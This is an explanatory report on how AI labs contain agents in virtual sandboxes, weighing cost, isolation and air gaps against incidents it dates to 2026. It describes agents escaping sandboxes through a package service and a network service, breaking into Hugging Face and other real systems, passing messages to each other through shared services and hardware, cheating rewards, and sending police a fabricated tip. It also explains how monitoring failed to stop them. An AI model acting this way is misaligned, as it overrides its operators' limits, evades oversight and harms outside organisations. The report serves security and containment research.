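For an agent that works on a task for ten minutes, a microVM's start-up time is negligible, while a fresh bare metal server would be idle for two-thirds of the time. A lab could keep servers running between tasks, but it would have to clean them thoroughly after each agent or risk passing something from one agent to the next.

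Firecracker's memory overhead is also small, at about 5 gigabytes for a thousand microVMs. The kernels and programs inside them would need far more, perhaps half a gigabyte per microVM, or 500 gigabytes in total.

gVisor slows some operations after the start. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare agents, reported in March 2026 that gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to each new network connection and about 20–40% to sequential file reads. The model behind those agents took 500–3,000 milliseconds to answer, so even the worst delay per connection was at most 1% of the wait for the model. If a task spent a twentieth of its time reading files, the slower reads would make it 1–2% longer. Some agents would notice the difference more. *Sandlock* warns of extra costs for tools that build software, which can depend on fine details of how a kernel handles system calls and may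 not work at all on a substitute.

Full virtual machines on modern servers seem to lose little speed. AWS (2024) describes performance under its hypervisor as nearly indistinguishable from bare metal, and moving work to separate cards frees the main processors for customers. Microsoft makes a similar argument for Azure Boost, with network speeds of up to 200 gigabits per second, though both accounts come from the companies themselves. Customers have reported gains of 36% on AWS's Graviton5 machines, according to InfoQ, but the comparison was with older processors, so it doesn't measure how much the Isolation Engine slows the machines.

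### What a connected lab still depends on

Even a customer with a whole server to itself shares equipment with others. Microsoft places its dedicated hosts in the same data centres as ordinary ones and connects them to the same network and storage. A lab that rented an entire building for training could avoid most of this sharing. But the building would still be connected to the provider's wider network unless it were isolated like a classified government region.

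The provider's management systems use that connection to start servers, measure usage and install updates. AWS can replace the hypervisor under a running virtual machine almost without the customer noticing. Security fixes therefore arrive much faster than at an air-gapped site. But the lab depends on the provider to protect the keys that sign those updates and the systems that send commands.

The lab also has to protect its own cloud account. AWS's restrictions on its own operators don't apply to the customer's administrators, who can copy disks, start machines and change firewall rules. An intruder or AI agent that obtained an administrator's credentials could issue the same commands and copy the weights through an approved interface, even if the virtual machines remained isolated from other customers.

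Finally, the provider can't guarantee that the customer has configured everything correctly. For rented virtual machines, Microsoft's *Azure guidance for secure isolation* makes the company responsible up to the hypervisor and the customer responsible for the layers above it. If a lab's rules let an execution server reach the internet, even a flawless hypervisor won't stop an agent from using that route. The DNS mistake that let a model out of OpenAI's offline environment on 20 September was a fault of this kind, and stronger isolation between virtual machines would not have corrected it. A lab can use software to check every rule change and hire people to search for forgotten routes, but each new service or exception is another chance to make a mistake.

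## Why AI labs train and test agents in virtual sandboxes

An AI agent in training needs a clean computer for each attempt at a task, often for only a few minutes, and a lab may run tens of thousands of attempts at once. Labs use virtual sandboxes because they can create and replace virtual machines at that pace, which they mostly can't do with physical ones. Labs also gave many of these sandboxes some connection to the outside, for reasons mostly unrelated to virtualisation, and the main containment failures of 2026 came through those connections.

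### A clean machine for every attempt

Suppose a lab wants to teach an agent to fix bugs. One attempt goes roughly like this:

1. The control program starts a sandbox from a stored image, which contains the faulty code and the tools to run it.
2. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands in the sandbox, one step at a time.
3. When the agent submits its work, a grading program tests the repaired code and produces a score.
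4. The control program passes the score to the training process and destroys the sandbox.

Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps that led to high scores more likely. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* quotes Casey Chu, who helped develop the ChatGPT agent, as saying that the developers give the model tools, "lock it in a room, and it experiments." The model learns very little from one attempt, so a lab usually runs many attempts at the same task and compares their scores.

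The comparison is fair only if every attempt starts from the same state. If one agent left its repaired file behind, the next could copy it and get full marks, and training would then reward searching for leftovers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that searched another company's sandbox in case an earlier agent had solved its task there. An agent can also delete files or change settings that the next one needs. Destroying the sandbox after each attempt prevents both problems.

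Separate sandboxes are also meant to keep agents from helping each other. OpenAI intends most of its agents to work alone in training and tests, although it lets some delegate work to others. Giving each agent its own sandbox prevents such help only if the agents share no service where they can leave messages.

### Thirty thousand agents, virtual or physical

In July 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI could train agents across hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once. In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at a time on one internal platform. Anthropic's figure covers only that platform, so the two numbers don't show which company runs more agents. The records of past work are even more numerous, as the title of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* indicates.

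Anthropic's figure is enough to compare virtual machines with physical ones. If 30,000 agents each spend ten minutes on a task, the lab has to supply:

30,000 / 600 seconds = 50 clean machines per second, or 4.3 million a day

If each sandbox needs two virtual processors and 4 gigabytes of memory, a large server with 192 processor cores, or 384 virtual processors, can hold 192 sandboxes, and the lab needs 157 servers. Starting a microVM takes about an eighth of a second, which hardly affects the total.

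With physical machines, each agent needs its own small computer, and each computer is out of use while the lab wipes and restarts it. The number required is:

computers = agents × (task time + reset time) / task time

The lab needs 36,000 computers if a reset takes two minutes, and 90,000 if it takes 20 minutes, as it can for a bare metal server at AWS. The next table assumes that a small computer costs $500, a large server costs $40,000, and one machine in twenty fails each year.

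| | MicroVMs on large servers | Small computers, 2-minute reset | Small computers, 20-minute reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 157 | 36,000 | 90,000 |
| Purchase price | $6.3 million | $18 million | $45 million |
| Failures per year | 8 | 1,800 | 4,500 |

Physical machines would cost little to buy compared with a $10 billion training cluster, so money isn't the main obstacle to using them. The lab would also have to connect tens of thousands of computers, repair several a day, and trust that nothing survived in any computer's firmware after a reset. With 300,000 agents, there would be ten times as many computers to buy, connect and repair.

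Researchers can also save, restore and branch a virtual machine, which they can't do with a physical one. Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, described how researchers can do this with the sandboxes of long-running agents in a talk on sandbox design on 1 July 2026, which the technology news site The Stack covered. If an agent has worked for six hours and faces an important decision, researchers can copy its whole machine and try several continuations without repeating the six hours.

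Physical machines are more practical for a small number of dangerous tests. ExploitGym, which OpenAI's agents were attempting in July, has 898 hacking tasks. Giving each task its own $500 computer would cost about $450,000. But the computers would still need a connection to the model, so replacing virtual machines with physical ones does not create an air gap.

### Why the sandboxes had connections

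Software installation was the most common reason. A lab can't always predict which of the huge number of available packages a coding agent will need. OpenAI let some sandboxes use a package service that it hosted itself. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes such a sandbox as having no route to the open internet except this service, which fetched software from public repositories. The service therefore needed internet access, which gave it the same weakness as any proxy.

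Web research tasks need websites as well as packages. A lab that sells an agent for searching websites, filling in forms and using online tools wants to train and test it on those activities. Real websites are an easy source of tasks because other people already build and maintain them.

Realism matters most in security tests, because labs use them to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. A test that underestimates a model's abilities can lead to safeguards that are too weak. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that test environments often contain realistic details for this reason. It adds that most of Anthropic's cyber tests are supposed to have no internet connection.

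Machines need some connections that are unrelated to the agent's task, such as those for looking up network addresses, proving their identity to other machines, and sending out logs and measurements. Each of these services is a possible path to the outside, though engineers may not think of it as internet access.

A common objection to air-gapped training is that a lab can't train a model wholly offline if the model will search live data, ask users for feedback and write code that calls outside services, because it has to practise these things. The objection is strongest for services that respond to what the agent does, such as a booking site, because a saved page can't accept a booking. It is weaker for reading, since an agent can learn to find a fact in a stored copy of an encyclopedia. A lab can also build imitation services and use another model to play the user, and how much the training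 suffers then depends on how good the imitations are.

### What the isolation rested on

In July, OpenAI used virtual machines whose only outside connection was the package service, and the isolation failed because agents found previously unknown flaws in that service. Anthropic used test environments that another company had set up to be offline, but a misconfiguration left them connected. On 20 September, an agent got past the network restrictions around OpenAI's offline environment through a network service it could still reach.

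None of these failures required an agent to break out of a virtual machine. Bhardwaj had argued for microVMs, and The Stack notes that, according to OpenAI's early disclosures, the design of the sandboxes was not the problem. The virtual machines may still have been insecure. When OpenAI later told teams of its own agents to attack its research environments, they found ways out of virtual machines, ETV Bharat reports. The agents in July may have had an easier route.

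The companies had also done too little testing or monitoring. OpenAI had tested its sandbox but missed the flaws. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its partner's environments stayed connected from April, when the earliest incident took place, until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

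Serious incidents were rare in those records. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which the model had broken into real systems. At that rate, the 4.3 million daily attempts in the example above would produce about 180 break-ins a day. That figure is probably too high, because ordinary training tasks are much less likely than hacking tests to lead to a break-in. But with so many attempts, a lab still can't rely on a safeguard that works 99.99% of the time.

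Companies found more incidents as they searched further. The Next Web reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September, in an environment from the same partner. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

### The calls for air-gapped testing

Several security specialists concluded that labs should run their most dangerous tests on physically disconnected computers. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of Sophos, who wanted a complete air gap, said OpenAI's precautions were clearly not enough for the model it was testing.

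Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the sandboxes' access to the package service was "entirely unnecessary". Keirstead suggested that agents instead send their requests to human operators or to other agents outside the sandbox, who would put the packages in a read-only location. Keirstead also said that high-security tests normally put the sandbox behind a hardware data diode.

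Keeping packages in a read-only location is a good idea with or without an air gap. According to OpenAI, agents used the package service to exchange messages, which they couldn't have done without write access. Placing packages there by hand would also remove the automatic link to public repositories.

Human operators could handle requests for missing packages during a test of a few hundred tasks, especially if they stocked the likely packages beforehand. Training is harder. If 1% of the 4.3 million daily attempts in the example needed a missing package, operators would receive about 43,000 requests a day, which at one minute each is full-time work for 90 people. The number would fall quickly because many requests would be for the same packages, but a ten-minute task would often end before anyone answered. For training, the lab would need to stock many packages in advance and accept that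 some attempts would fail.

A diode between the model and the sandbox would stop an agent from working, because data can cross a diode in only one direction and the agent must both send commands and receive results. A lab could instead put both the inference server and the execution servers inside the isolated area, with a diode at its outer edge that only lets data in. Software and new models could then enter through the diode, and staff could carry the test results out.

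Like Pilling, the software developer Martin Alderson concludes that labs should run hacking tests only on clusters with no internet access. He considers this the obvious lesson because, he argues, AI researchers are used to safeguards that usually work, such as a filter that catches most harmful requests, while security engineers expect a fix for a known flaw to work every time.

Alderson also points out that better detection would not have been enough. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and staff correctly linked the activity to a hacking test but decided they didn't need to stop it. An air gap would have protected Hugging Face even if the staff had made the same decision.

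### The case for supervised tests on the live internet

Other specialists want some tests to have more contact with the internet. Dan Lahav, head of the AI-testing company Irregular, told Insurance Journal that measuring a model's abilities requires getting "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Lahav and others suggest controlled access to realistic online environments, which could include the internet.

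Irregular built the environments whose open connections let Anthropic's models break into real systems. The company sells tests, so it has an interest in keeping realistic ones possible, but Lahav's argument still deserves attention. A real company network has forgotten machines and odd settings that the builders of a copy would not think to include, so tests on copies might underestimate how well a model can exploit them.

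The disagreement is partly about what supervision can do, and OpenAI's evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had similar monitors in July but did not run them on those tests. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model was given the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

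The monitoring was running on 20 September. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that OpenAI's staff received a highest-priority alert within 12 minutes of the first reply from outside, and that a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. But the model continued for almost two and a half hours before somebody stopped it. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds could take about 900 steps in that time. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff should have stopped the model much sooner.

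Deliberate tests on the live internet have also caused problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for a security test. According to Anthropic, the institute disclosed on 4 August that the model had then taken a series of unauthorised actions online. Less dangerous tests caused trouble too. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how, in July, an agent working through example tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. The police treated it as spam, and Anthropic found out 72 days later.

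Anthropic has kept the option of live tests. When an outside tester wants internet access for an unreleased Anthropic model, the two will first try to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its agreed scope. After the September delay, an automatic stop seems essential. A lab could also ask the owners of a few real systems for permission to attack them, but it would still need to keep the agent out of every other system on the internet.

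Live tests are probably best used for the few questions that an offline copy can't answer. A lab could run the same test offline thousands of times, pick the few runs whose results seem to depend on realism, and repeat only those live, under close supervision. This would mean fewer risky runs while keeping some of the information that Lahav wants.

### Anthropic's restrictions

In August, Anthropic disclosed that its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. The change was part of a company-wide security effort that began in early April, and Anthropic did most of the work before it discovered the break-ins in July. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

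Alderson infers from the announcement that the clusters previously lacked good outbound filtering. That is plausible, although a cluster can block many specific connections without blocking everything by default. The new setting would not have prevented those break-ins, because they happened in another company's environments.

Anthropic announced the upload limits that protect its weights in May 2025. These limits do little to contain an agent, because it needs to send only a few hundred bytes to log in to someone's server. Containing an agent requires blocking uploads, not just limiting their size.

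For hacking tests, Anthropic now asks testers to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model, and it follows the same rules itself. The model's access keys must stay outside the sandbox, so that an agent that takes full control of its machine can't use them to start further copies of itself. Testers must confirm the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

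In the tests that led to break-ins, Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and the models treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic now recommends phrasing the limit as an order, "You should not access the internet", because an order still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network.

In October, Anthropic extended its restrictions on live internet access to all its internal evaluations. They will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic dropped some public tests and moved others offline. When it tried its new blocking tools on the reported cases, they stopped all of them, but the company already knew those cases, so this is weak evidence that the tools would stop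 new ones. For training, Anthropic had paused its higher-risk task settings for several weeks in the summer, then resumed most of them with a system that monitors for escape attempts.

### OpenAI's offline world

OpenAI went further in training. After its temporary stop in July, it soon restored a more limited way for frontier models to run code, then reviewed each type of work before deciding whether it could resume. The company said the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

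The September escape came after these changes. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) points out that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had disclosed since announcing the changes. The company paused training again and resumed on 1 October with all its frontier models confined to the offline world.

Agents in OpenAI's training environment can browse stored pages and use code environments. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that they can communicate only with authorised agents. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* lists restricted containers, virtual machines, network controls and monitoring as the barriers around the environment.

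These measures isolate the cluster from the internet, but they don't create an air gap. OpenAI's researchers still direct their experiments remotely, according to Clubic, so the cluster has a live connection to their workplaces. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the July incident OpenAI also kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. These links are physical and automatic, and NIST's definition of an air gap excludes both kinds of connection.

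OpenAI's attacking agents found flaws in almost every one of those services, and the flaws gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since installed patches, tightened its network restrictions and informed the suppliers. It says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect, so security still depends on the monitors and on somebody responding to them.

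On 23 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research said they had also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to UA.News. OpenAI plans to keep attacking its own environments, and now requires a campaign of simulated attacks before each frontier training run. These attacks should expose many mistakes, but a more capable model may find flaws that the attacking agents missed.

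An air gap would remove the path to the internet that these flaws exposed. It would not have stopped agents in separate virtual machines from exchanging information through shared processor hardware, as they did in the same exercise. To prevent that, a lab could give each agent its own physical server, or at least keep the most capable agents from sharing one. The air gap would also bring the overhead that Steven Adler described.

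The offline world does less to secure the weights. It closes some routes by which a thief or a model could send them out, but researchers still have remote access, which a foreign intelligence service could try to use.

### What models may lose by training offline

OpenAI says that neither training nor "most evaluation" needs the live internet, but nobody has published a comparison of models trained in the offline world with models trained on the open web.

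Storing the web pages for a sandbox should not be a problem. A billion pages at 100 kilobytes each would take 100 terabytes, a tiny amount for a frontier lab. Reinforcement learning also uses much less data than the earlier training on text. Issa Fulford, who worked on the ChatGPT agent, told The Decoder that OpenAI builds small, high-quality sets of tasks by starting from what it wants the agent to do. A team that chooses its tasks can store the pages those tasks are likely to need.

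An agent may still want a page that nobody saved. If the store holds a share c of the pages an agent would visit, and the agent visits n pages, the chance that it finds them all is:

cⁿ

If a research task involves 30 pages, a store with 99.9% of the pages has a 97% chance of containing all 30. The chance falls to 74% if the store has 99% of the pages, and to 21% if it has 95%. These figures assume that each page is equally likely to be missing and that the agent needs every one. In practice, the agent can often find the same fact elsewhere, so the effect of missing pages should be smaller.

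Gaps in the store can also make agents less safe. When an agent can't complete a task in the intended way, it often looks for another way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had not been solved by any of its models before the incident, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during it. Search Engine Journal reported that an unreleased Anthropic model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. A lab that trains agents in an unreliable offline world could teach them to look for ways out of it.

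The labs already struggle to keep their tasks working. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. An offline web adds many more parts that can break, so the lab has to test each task and remove any that can't be solved.

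Stored pages are useful for training because they stay the same for every attempt at a task. A live website can change between attempts, or block an agent that visits too often, and the agent's score then depends partly on luck.

The hardest loss to measure is the experience of acting on real people and companies. An imitation shop can teach an agent how to place an order, but a mistaken order for a thousand items has no consequences there. A model that has only ever used imitations might learn to treat every website as one. During one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. The case shows how much damage this mistake can do, but not that offline training causes it, because Anthropic attributes much of its models' behaviour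 to the false statement that they had no internet access.

A model trained offline will also use the live web for the first time in a later test or after release. By then it should have the safeguards that labs add to their products, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. Waiting until then is safer than training the model on the live web without safeguards. But if the model has learned bad habits from imitations of the web, the lab will discover them late, when correcting them may require more training.

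OpenAI intends to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but according to Engadget it hasn't explained what those safeguards would be. It could help itself decide by running supervised trials with a small model, training one copy offline and another with limited live access, then comparing how well each does on real websites and how often each breaks a rule.
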